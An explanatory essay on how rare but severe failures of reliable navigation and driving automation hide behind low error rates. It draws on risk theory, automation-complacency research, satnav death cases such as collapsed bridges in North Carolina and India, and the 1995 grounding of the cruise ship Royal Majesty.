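# Rare but severe failures of reliable automation in navigation and driving

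## Why a low error rate can hide the failures that matter

Automation in navigation and driving covers the devices and software that find a position, choose a route, hold a course or steer a vehicle. Examples include dashboard satellite navigation, ship and aircraft autopilots, and driverless taxis. Most of these systems work nearly all the time, and many make fewer mistakes than people do at the same job. But a ship has run aground because of a fault nobody on board noticed, and an airliner has crashed after its autopilot switched off.

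Events like these are called *tail failures*, after the thin far end of a statistical distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. They are rare, and they do far more harm than the system's ordinary errors. An error rate counts a tail failure as one error, the same as a missed turning, so an excellent error rate alone doesn't show whether a system is a good choice for serious use.

### What the errors cost

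The usual way to bring cost in is to calculate an *expected loss*. For each thing that can go wrong, multiply its probability by its cost, then add up the products. In the notation of TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, that is

E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where each p is the probability of one scenario and each d is the damage it does.

Suppose that in 10,000 trips a person makes 100 errors that each cause 1 unit of harm. In the same number of trips, a machine makes ten such errors and one that causes far more harm.

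| In 10,000 trips | Person | Machine, worst error costs 500 | Machine, worst error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| Loss from ordinary errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from the worst error | none | 500 | 50 |
| Total loss | 100 | 510 | 60 |

The machine errs about nine times less often than the person. If its worst error causes a loss of 500, its total losses are still five times the person's. With the same error rate but a worst loss of 50, its total is well below the person's, and the two break even at 90. Anyone who recommends the machine therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the loss from an error that happens once in 10,000 trips, which is usually the figure with the least data behind it.

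Even the expected loss leaves out information. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the slogan that risk is probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They defined risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. An analyst can use this list to draw a risk curve, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. No single number can show that the curves for the person and the machine in the table cross. The person has a 1% chance per trip of losing 1 unit or more, and no chance of losing more than 1. The machine's curve starts much lower, at 0.11%, but stays at 0.01% for larger losses up to 500.

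The better summary of risk depends on who is using it. An insurer that covers millions of trips can rely on the expected loss, at least while the losses are dents and delays. Someone deciding whether to put a family in the car might reasonably want to know how severe the worst failures are and how likely they are.

### Adding a person who watches

Many automated systems come with a *human backup*, a person whose task is to notice when the automation fails and to take over. A failure then does harm only if the backup doesn't catch it in time. Call the share of failures that slip past the backup the *miss rate*. Then:

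harm rate = automation failure rate × miss rate

An aid that fails once in 100 trips will fail 100 times in 10,000 trips. If its user misses 5% of those failures, 5 of them do harm. An aid that fails once in 1,000 trips will fail only 10 times in 10,000. But if the user has come to rely on it and misses 60% of those failures, 6 do harm, so the trips are slightly more dangerous even though the aid is ten times more reliable.

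These figures are invented. The better aid would still have the lower harm rate with any miss rate under 50%, and experimenters have had to measure how far real miss rates climb. But the formula shows that the machine's reliability alone does not determine the harm rate.

A human backup's miss rate has to be measured on the failures the machine has, not on hazards in general. The case for human backups rests on people and machines failing in different ways. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper about people and AI systems checking for hazards together, argues that the pair fails only when both miss the same hazard, so even a mediocre machine can help a lot if its errors are largely unrelated to the person's. The paper cites medical studies in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% once clinicians had AI support. On the road, though, a car and its driver can easily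 miss the same hazard, for example when low sun dazzles both the camera and the driver. A driver who spots 95% of all hazards may therefore spot far fewer of the ones the car misses.

A backup can also cause harm by stepping in when nothing was wrong, which the formula doesn't account for. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which teams of people and AI often did worse than the AI alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) give a fuller test in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, they compare the misses and false alarms of each, weighted by how much harm each mistake does and how often failures occur. This frequency matters a great deal when failures are rare. With the better aid above, 9,990 of the 10,000 trips go fine. A user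 who wrongly takes over on one in 1,000 of those makes about ten needless interventions, as many as there were real failures to catch. In a car most of these might mean only a moment's braking, but that is less certain in a cockpit.

### Why better automation can make a worse backup

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that we should expect the miss rate to rise as the machine improves. The paper is mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

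Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate and to monitor the rest. Operators must therefore do the hard parts of the work without the easy parts that used to keep them in practice.

Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

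Skills fade without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner when they have to take over. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the wobble. Takeovers also usually happen because something has gone wrong, so they call for more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

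A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then it may be too late to save the process. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions as it makes them "an impossible task", because the owners installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

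Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. The system should shut itself down where doing so is inexpensive. A failure that unfolds in seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

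How much of this applies to driving is debatable. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and collected no new data. A driver also has more to look at than an operator watching a steady dial, though the automation failure the driver is watching for may not occur for months. Later researchers turned the argument into a prediction that the more the automation does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Wickens's lecture slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, summarize this as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" and base it on a 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on expert operators in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. Defenders of the prediction replied that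 the simulation's design limited what it could show. A rise in the miss rate from 5% to 60% is therefore a possibility to check for in each system and probably not a general law.

### Complacency and bias

People fail as a backup to automation mostly because of two habits. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has worked well so far, as when a driver stops looking at the road and never sees a stalled lorry. *Automation bias* means acting on a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gave none, despite other evidence at hand, as when a driver reads a "road closed" sign but carries on because the route on the screen goes that way.

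Complacency is closer to ordinary learning from misleading experience than to laziness. Wickens points out that if a failure happens 0.1% of the time across all users, the typical user never encounters it, so that user's own history supports complete trust.

People who see automation fail once don't stay more watchful for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI coding agents, found that participants caught a hidden defect more often when it came right after a visible failure. The advantage shrank when a correct piece of work came in between. Supervising code differs greatly from supervising a car, but the pattern is what we would expect from older research on automation.

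### Supervised and driverless cars

For road vehicles the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5.

A *supervised driving system* (Level 2) steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch and remains responsible. The standard example is lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. According to SAE (2021)'s summary chart, "you are driving" when such features are on, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel. A *driverless system* (Level 4) does all the driving within set limits, and nobody at the wheel is expected to take over. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi, which may not have pedals or a steering wheel. A Level 3 system drives itself in some conditions but can call on a person to take over.

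These levels describe who has which job, not how well they do it. Under the international standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who fails to monitor the road is neglecting the role but still has it. "Level 2" therefore gives no information about the miss rate. At Level 4 there is no backup at the wheel, so the miss rate is effectively 100%. This removes Bainbridge's problem of the bored driver, but the system has to handle everything a driver would have caught.

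The "set limits" are the system's *operating domain*, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive or a regulator permits it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

### How an average misleads

An accurate average can still measure the wrong outcome. AI agents are usually scored by the share of tasks they complete, which counts a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize this practice in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the breach is. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and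 causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Aviation has long treated the worst outcome separately, and they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

An error rate can also mislead when the record is too short to include a rare failure. The machine in the first table has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips without the one severe error expected in that many trips. Its record would then show ten trivial mistakes against the person's hundred, and it would look like the obvious choice. Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis should always include an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability partly from the fact that none of them has happened yet. It is hard to determine how much trouble-free driving would make that probability small.

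The average may also come from test conditions that differ from those of actual use. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 trips on dry roads and once in 100 in snow. If 99% of its test trips are on dry roads, it will average about one failure in 5,000 trips. In a town where half the trips are in snow, the same system will fail about once in 200 trips. Comparisons between an automated fleet and a *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers, can be skewed in the same way. If the human figure includes driving on icy roads and the fleet stays parked when it freezes, the comparison favours the fleet.

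Finally, an average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. A *common-cause failure* is one fault or blind spot that makes several devices or vehicles fail in the same way. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on average once in 1,000 days. If the stalls are independent, about one car stops each day and a tow truck removes it. If they all come from one shared fault, the city has no stalls for 999 days and then 1,000 cars blocking its junctions on the same day. The rate per car is the same in both cases. Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as fatigue and difficulty driving in fog, but no software update can make them all stop at once. Shared software also allows a single correction to reach every vehicle. In the United States, such corrections often go out under a *safety recall*, a formal notice to the road safety regulator that a vehicle has a safety defect,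 though the owner may not have to take the car anywhere for the repair.

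## Drivers who followed satellite navigation into danger

A navigation app only gives advice, so the driver acts as its human backup by deciding whether to follow it. Drivers are usually good at this, and most who come to a "road closed" sign on the recommended route take another route. But drivers have also followed their apps off broken bridges, onto railway tracks and deep into deserts, often enough that the phenomenon has a nickname, "death by GPS".

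### How turn-by-turn guidance works

The app first has to locate the car. Its receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites at known positions and converts each delay into a distance. It needs three satellites to work out its position and a fourth to correct the error in its own clock. Under an open sky, the result is usually accurate to within several metres. Tall buildings reflect the signals and make the position error larger, and a jammer or a false signal can make it much larger.

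A satellite position that is off by several metres can make the car appear to be in the field beside the road. The software therefore moves the position to the nearest road on its map, a step called map matching. This is nearly always right, but the screen shows the car on a road even when it isn't on one.

The map is a network of junctions joined by road segments. Each segment has a shape and a list of *attributes*, such as its speed limit, its surface, its width and the height of any bridge above it. The app also has to match the name of the destination to a point on this network. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a couple bound for Denmark who wanted Puttgarden, on the island of Fehmarn, but ended up in Puttgarten, on the German island of Rügen, because one letter was wrong.

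To choose a route, the software gives every segment a cost and searches for the chain of segments with the lowest total. For the fastest route, the cost is time:

cost of route = l₁/v₁ + l₂/v₂ + … + lₙ/vₙ

where each l is the length of a segment and each v is the speed the software expects there. For the shortest route it ignores the speeds and adds up the lengths. The provider can choose other goals too. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, reported on a ten-city test in which Google gave some drivers slower routes and congestion eased.

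Suppose a driver can reach a destination by 90 km of highway, which takes an hour at 90 km/h, or by 50 km of dirt track. If the map doesn't record the track's surface, the software might assume a speed of 60 km/h, calculate 50 minutes and recommend the track. A car that can manage only 20 km/h on it will need two and a half hours, if it gets through.

The route search makes this kind of error worse. It compares many possible routes and keeps the one with the shortest estimated travel time, so it tends to pick roads whose difficulty the map understates. A collapsed bridge is the extreme case. No car can cross it, but an outdated map still treats it as a few seconds of driving, so it may appear to be the quickest way across the river.

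Last, the app turns the route into arrows and spoken instructions. "Turn right" works well where there is one road on the right, but if a railway is just beside that road, a driver could turn onto the tracks by mistake.

### What 158 news reports contain

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of these incidents. The researchers asked police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two US federal safety agencies, and confirmed that nobody kept an authoritative record. So they used newspaper reports, a method borrowed from public health research on events that official statistics don't separate out, such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs.

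They searched a large news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards, adjusting their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant. That gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and removed opinion columns and duplicate reports of the same event, leaving 158 articles, each about a different incident.

Two coders, both with master's degrees in computer science and in geography or a related field, then classified each incident by what happened, how serious it was and what part the technology played. To check that they understood the categories the same way, both coded the same 40 articles. Their agreement on the technological cause was good for judgements of this sort, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

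The incidents killed 52 people, two of them children. These deaths occurred in 45 incidents according to the paper's text, but 44 according to its table. The table is probably right, since its categories add up to the total of 158 incidents. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. The other 91 involved property damage, legal trouble or a badly disrupted trip. In one of these, skiers heading for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

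Crashes made up 57% of the incidents. In another 20%, people got stranded or stuck, and 16% were long detours. A few drivers trespassed or travelled for kilometres on the wrong side of the road.

Single-vehicle collisions accounted for 57% of the crashes, against 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to US police. Collisions with walls, buildings, guardrails and low bridges accounted for 42%, against less than 2% in the police data. We'd expect this pattern if navigation devices were sending vehicles down roads too narrow or too low for them. We'd also expect it if newspapers were more likely to report the unusual crashes. A lorry driver who follows a satnav and gets stuck under a bridge makes a good story, while a reporter covering an ordinary rear-end collision may never learn that an app was running. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the study can't separate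 them.

For about 120 of the incidents, the reports had enough detail for the coders to name a technological cause. Arranged by the steps of guidance, their counts look like this:

| Step | What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the car | Wrong position | 0 |
| Finding the destination | Wrong coordinates, or a similar name | 15 |
| Road network | Missing or wrong roads and other objects | 5 |
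| Road attributes | Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 |
| Choosing the route | Unsuitable or poorly explained preference | 18 |
| Giving instructions | Ambiguous or confusing speech or display | 18 |

Missing or wrong attributes were involved in 64 of these cases (53%). The coders traced 30 of them to the physical character of the road, mainly its width or surface, and 17 to the clearance under a bridge or other obstacle. Trucks had this kind of trouble more often than other vehicles. Only five incidents involved features that were missing from the map or misplaced on it. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies were adding roads faster than they were collecting the information needed to route people along them safely.

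The study's count of zero for positioning may be too low, because someone who interviews a driver after an incident can easily learn that the road was unpaved but is unlikely to learn that the receiver was 15 metres off. The study also includes three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks parallel to a road, and a few in which they drove on the wrong side of a divided highway, all in the evening. Map matching likely contributed to these, because the screen would have shown the car on the correct road. The position error in such cases is small and normal, but the software hides it from the driver, who could otherwise respond to it. The zero is better evidence that large position errors are a rare cause of disaster than that position never matters.

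Distraction also played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In five of those, the driver was using a feature unrelated to following the route at that moment. One of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, and neither a perfect map nor more scepticism about the route would have prevented that. Of the 52 deaths in the study, the number caused by trusting a bad route is therefore lower than the total, perhaps much lower.

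The study can't give a rate, because its data don't include the number of trips people made with navigation or the incidents that no newspaper covered. Newspapers are more likely to cover deaths, which would make navigation incidents look deadlier than they are. But some deaths could also be missed, because a driver who dies alone can't tell anyone that the app was on. Also, 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, so the pattern may be different elsewhere.

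### Shortcuts through empty country

One of the 158 reports concerns a Canadian couple in rural Nevada. They picked the "shortest path" option on their navigation device, and the route included a little-maintained road. They were stuck for 49 days, and the husband died.

In a narrow sense the device made no mistake, because the couple asked for the shortest route and got it. But it didn't indicate what they would be giving up for the shorter distance. Lin and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on everyday navigation, in which drivers complained of having too few routes to choose from. Here the device offered a route that should have been left out, and that route looked as harmless as the others.

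The same wrong turn in a suburb would have delayed them by ten minutes. The harm from a bad route depends on how far away help is, whether the phone has a signal and how the weather changes, and the cost formula includes none of these. Strandings in the study were more common than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather. A British couple and their children spent four days on what they thought was a useful shortcut, an unsealed Australian road that torrential rain had turned to mud. A medical student from Quebec spent three days in the snow on a logging road.

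Navigation apps still suggest such routes. On November 19, 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). Google apologized. In the summer of 2026, a sheriff in Arizona was again warning people about the app.

When an app sends many drivers down the same bad route, each is less likely to doubt it, because headlights ahead seem to show that the track goes somewhere. The other cars add no information if their drivers are there because of the same app.

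A navigation error shared by many drivers can do harm even when each driver loses very little. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road through Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road instead. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reported that people in three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes. A count of errors per trip would record this as many trivial detours, but for the villages it was one serious failure, and most of the people it affected may not have been using the app. It was a common-cause failure, because one map error misdirected hundreds of drivers, whereas a driver who misreads a paper map does not misdirect others.

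### Two bridges

On the night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. It was raining, and he had recently moved to the area. His Jeep went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned. According to his family, he was following Google Maps (Schoenbaum, Associated Press, 2023).

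His family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, say in *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023) that local people called the bridge the "Bridge to Nowhere" and had repeatedly tried to get Google to stop routing traffic over it. This is one side's account, but the complaint comes with some documents. Schoenbaum describes a resident's 2020 report through the app's "suggest an edit" feature and an email from Google confirming it. WCNC Charlotte, a local television station, compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a break in the road where Google Maps did not. The correct information was therefore available, and at least one company had it on its map.

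Two years later, three men on their way to a wedding near Bareilly, in northern India, died when their car fell from an unfinished bridge to the bed of the Ramganga river. Police believe Google Maps led them to the bridge, according to the BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*. Floods had reportedly brought down part of the bridge earlier that year. Firstpost reported that there were no barricades or signs.

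Automation bias may not explain these deaths, because it requires contrary evidence for the driver to ignore. The study by Lin and colleagues has clear examples of the bias, such as a driver who went through a "yield" sign and hit a cyclist because the screen indicated straight on, and a woman in Belgium who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia. Both had road signs that contradicted the device. Paxson, on an unlit road with no barrier, apparently had nothing to contradict it. A driver who slowed to a crawl at every bridge on a wet night might have survived, but almost nobody drives like that, with or without an app.

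In both places the locals knew about the bridge. Nearly all Hickory residents given the same directions would have ignored them, while nearly all strangers driving at night would probably have missed the error. Coders in the study could tell whether the driver was local in roughly 100 incidents, and 78% of those involved drivers from outside the area. That figure doesn't prove that strangers run a higher risk per trip, because people also use navigation more when they're away from home. But the bridges show how the risk could arise, since people depend on guidance most where they can't check it. Some laboratory work suggests that following guidance also leaves people with a weaker memory of the places they pass through.

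A trial of a navigation system with drivers who know the area would find that they catch nearly all the bad routes. That result would be correct for those drivers, but it would not show how often drivers new to the area miss such routes.

A few concrete blocks would have made each bridge safe without better software. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) reports that within days of the Indian crash, the public works department built a wall and barricades at the entrance, and Google removed the route from its map.

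### An SUV on the light-rail line

On June 2, 2026, a 70-year-old woman drove an SUV onto the elevated light-rail tracks near Mount Baker Station in Seattle. She said she had been following GPS directions. Police said she seemed confused but not intoxicated (GDN Online, 2026).

The layout of the line helps explain the incident. Guessing Headlights (2026), a motoring site, points out that the first stretch of track past the junction is set in concrete, so a car can drive on it much as it would on a street. The SUV went about 1,500 feet. Sound Transit's *1 Line and 2 Line trains are delayed* lists the start of the disruption as 6:16 p.m., and normal service didn't return until about 10:30.

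The case resembles railway incidents from a decade earlier, including one in which a driver turned right onto the tracks beside a freeway ramp, drove along them for ten kilometres and jumped out before a train destroyed the car. But the evidence that guidance caused the Seattle incident is weak, because it rests on what a confused driver told the police, and nobody has published what her device displayed. She may have misunderstood a correct instruction, or the app may have had little to do with it. News reports that blame GPS, presumably including the 158 in the study, often rely on similar evidence, and drivers have an obvious reason to blame the device.

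### Who answers for a wrong map

Paxson's family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, along with the companies and the individual they say were responsible for the private road. News organizations do not appear to have reported a ruling, settlement or trial since then.

The family must show that Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his death. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023), a newsletter for business law teachers, notes that North Carolina is one of the few states that still allow the defence of contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the accident can lose the whole claim. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argues that Google should have responded better to users' corrections, but doubts that its failure to do so was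 legally negligent.

In *Rosenberg v. Harwood*, an earlier American case, a pedestrian in Utah sued Google after a car hit her on a road she was crossing on a Google Maps walking route. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge dismissed her claim because Google had no duty to warn her about the road. The precedent may not apply to the Hickory case, because a pedestrian can see that cars use a road, while Paxson could hardly have seen that his road ended. If the family is right, Google had also been warned about that specific bridge.

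Another route would be strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. This normally applies only to products, and Wasser (2023), in *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, asks whether navigation is a product or a service.

Police in India opened a criminal case. Deccan Herald reported that it named four public works engineers and included an unidentified Google Maps official. Google said it was assisting the investigation, according to The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024). No outcome seems to have become public. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* describes a disagreement over whether consumer protection law covers a free app. NewsX adds that Indian law largely protects such platforms as intermediaries, but may not protect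 a company that ignored timely warnings.

Warnings sent to the company seem to me the right focus for the law in both countries, because a company can read them even though it can't know the state of every bridge.

### Didn't people die following paper maps?

A contributor to *Death by GPS*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, wrote that "people were dying by paper maps before they were dying by GPS." Lin and colleagues think navigation technology has probably saved many lives by guiding people to emergency help and keeping them from getting lost.

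A rough calculation suggests that the objection could easily be right about the total number of deaths. The study found 52 deaths over about six and a half years, or about eight a year. During that period, more than 30,000 people died each year on US roads alone. If navigation prevented just one in 4,000 of those deaths, say by sparing drivers from reading a map at the wheel, it would have offset all the deaths in the study. If the newspapers missed nine deaths out of ten, it would need to prevent one in 400, which is still a small share. But nobody has shown that it prevents that many, and distraction by the screen increases the risk of a crash.

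Paper maps gave drivers some protection, mostly by accident. A road atlas leaves out many minor tracks and usually draws dirt roads differently from highways, so drivers, who have to choose the route themselves, can see what kind of road they are taking. Printed maps also go out of date, and every copy has the same mistakes, but a navigation system can select a road because a mistake in its data makes that road look like a shortcut.

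Finding out whether satellite navigation makes serious incidents more or less likely would require data that mostly exist in separate places. Map companies know how many trips people make with guidance and on what kinds of road. Police know about crashes, but would have to record whether an app was running and whether the driver was on its recommended route. With both sets of data, researchers could calculate the rate of serious incidents per million guided trips. They would then need to compare that rate with the rate for unguided drivers who were equally unfamiliar with equally difficult roads. Such drivers are now scarce, but crash records from the years when navigation devices were common in only some regions might help.

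Even if Google Maps does much more good than harm, its error in showing the Hickory bridge was just as bad. Google Maps without the bridge would have had all the same benefits, so avoiding the error did not require going back to paper maps.

### Making the advice safer

Lin and colleagues' most direct proposal is that map companies hold back a road segment until they have good data on its core attributes, including at least road type and clearance height. Applied strictly, this would remove many remote roads from the map, including some that people live on. Their second, less strict proposal is to route by vehicle type, so that the software can send a high-riding four-wheel drive along a rough track but keep an ordinary saloon off it. Satnavs made for trucks already let the driver enter the vehicle's height and weight. A phone app without these details can send a tall van onto a road with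 too little clearance, and the damage can be expensive.

The formula that software uses to choose routes could include weather in the same way. The researchers suggest that software shouldn't send saloon cars down dirt roads after 20 cm of rain in a day. After heavy snow and continued frost, it should keep them on the main roads, which ploughs reach first. Rules like these would address the strandings fairly well, because forecasts are available and the dangerous combinations of weather, road and vehicle are easy to describe.

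Effective warnings are harder to design. Many devices show a message at start-up telling the driver to pay attention to the road, but research on interfaces has found such blanket warnings ineffective. They appear on every trip, so they carry no information about the risks of a particular one. A warning tied to the risk would appear rarely and be specific, for example that the shortest route includes 40 km of unmaintained road. Such a warning could have helped the Nevada couple. Where a railway or another carriageway runs close beside the road, the software could also match the car's position to the road less readily and ask the driver to check which one the car is on. For drivers far from home, the researchers propose an "easiest" route that favours highways and avoids complicated junctions. To reduce distraction, which better map data would not address, they would also disable extras such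 as restaurant searches until the car stops.

None of this would necessarily have saved the four men on the bridges. Temporary blockages account for only three of the study's 64 attribute cases, and the problem at Hickory was less that Google lacked information than that it did not act on a correction sent through its existing system for reporting errors. A company that closes a road whenever one user asks will produce many false closures, which can cause harm, as the A9 case showed. A company that waits for certainty will leave some broken bridges open. Sheridan and Parasuraman advise weighing misses and false alarms by their consequences. A false closure on a quiet residential street delays a few drivers by a few minutes, so one credible report ought to be enough there. On a main road the company could reasonably ask for more. It could also show drivers an unconfirmed report as a warning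 while somebody checks it.

Phone movements, which map companies already use to estimate traffic, could also help them find impassable roads. No phone had crossed Snow Creek on that bridge for nine years. On a very quiet road, this might only mean that nobody had tried. But a place where cars on the recommended route keep stopping and turning round is worth checking, and companies could find it before anyone complains or dies.

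Fixes of this kind will matter more as driving becomes automated. Clearer spoken instructions are no use to a driverless car, as Lin and colleagues observed, but it needs correct road attributes even more than a human driver does.

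## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. (Distances at sea are in nautical miles, of 1.85 km.) The ship's map was correct, whereas most of the road incidents came from map errors. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the only faulty part in the ship's navigation equipment was one cable connection. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) joined the Coast Guard's inquiry, and the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the main account of the accident.

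### A loose cable

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on June 9 for a 41-hour trip to Boston. Half an hour later the navigator compared the ship's GPS position with its position from Loran-C, an older radio system with transmitters on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52 p.m. the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate from its connector, and at about 1:12 p.m. satellite positions stopped for good. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it, but the investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose.

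The GPS receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last satellite position, heading and speed. This method doesn't account for the sideways push of wind and current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the *Royal Majesty* towards the shoals off Nantucket.

When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It also showed "DR" and "SOL", the latter meaning that it had no valid satellite solution, in small letters on a screen three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The installer had not connected a loud external alarm, though the receiver had a connection for one.

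The receiver also marked every position it sent to the autopilot as invalid. Its maker, Raytheon, assumed that other devices would check this mark. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to check it, because its engineers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, stop sending or repeat one position. The industry's data standard had no code for a GPS receiver that was dead reckoning. So the autopilot steered by these estimated positions as if they were satellite fixes, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

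This was a *silent fallback*, a switch to a worse source of information that leaves the output looking the same. The ship would have been safer without the fallback. In tests after the accident, a receiver that had lost its speed and heading inputs as well as its satellites kept repeating its last position. At 19 knots, the ship would have moved 200 metres from a frozen position in about 20 seconds, which would have set off a loud autopilot alarm. With dead reckoning, the position kept moving at a believable speed in a believable direction, so nothing prompted anyone to check it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way, and that advice applies here almost literally.

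### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate, compared this with the position from the GPS receiver, and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. While the satellites were available, this was a useful test. After the cable came loose, both figures came from dead reckoning, with the same compass and the same speed log:

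receiver's position = true position + drift

autopilot's estimate = true position + drift

difference = 0

However far the ship drifted, the drift cancelled out.

Loran-C did not use those inputs, and it gave the correct position where the ship grounded. The autopilot received Loran-C data throughout the voyage, but it was designed to use one source at a time, and the crew had selected GPS. If it had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions, they would have differed by the drift plus any Loran-C error.

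The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. If the drift was steady, an alarm that compared GPS with an accurate independent source would have sounded long before the grounding.

| Difference that triggers the alarm | Time for the drift to reach it | Time left before the grounding |
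|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 13 minutes | 33 hours |
| 1 mile | 2 hours | 31 hours |
| 2 miles | 4 hours | 29 hours |
| 5 miles | 10 hours | 23 hours |

The smallest threshold, 200 metres, would not have worked in practice. Near Bermuda the navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both were working, so the alarm would have sounded constantly until somebody turned it off. A two-mile threshold would have allowed for this difference and still triggered the alarm within six hours, on the first evening, even if Loran-C had been a full mile out in the direction that hid the drift. Near the US coast, where the two systems normally agreed to within about 500 metres, the crew could have used a lower threshold.

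So even a mediocre second source was good enough for the comparison, provided that its errors had nothing to do with the loose cable.

### What the officers checked

The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on the paper chart every hour, and they did. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver that also supplied the radar map's position, so the chart and the map agreed wherever the ship actually was. In *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, Johnson, Shea and Holloway call this redundancy little more than "skin deep". They add that each officer assumed colleagues were consulting other sources.

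To plot a fix, an officer had to read a screen that also showed "DR" and "SOL". The officers all knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. They had seen them many times before, during spells of poor reception they called "chopping", when the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually went off. They had probably learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the small letters, and the alarm did not go off this time. Chopping had also become rarer since February 1995, when the company moved the antenna to improve reception. The move may have put the cable where people could kick it.

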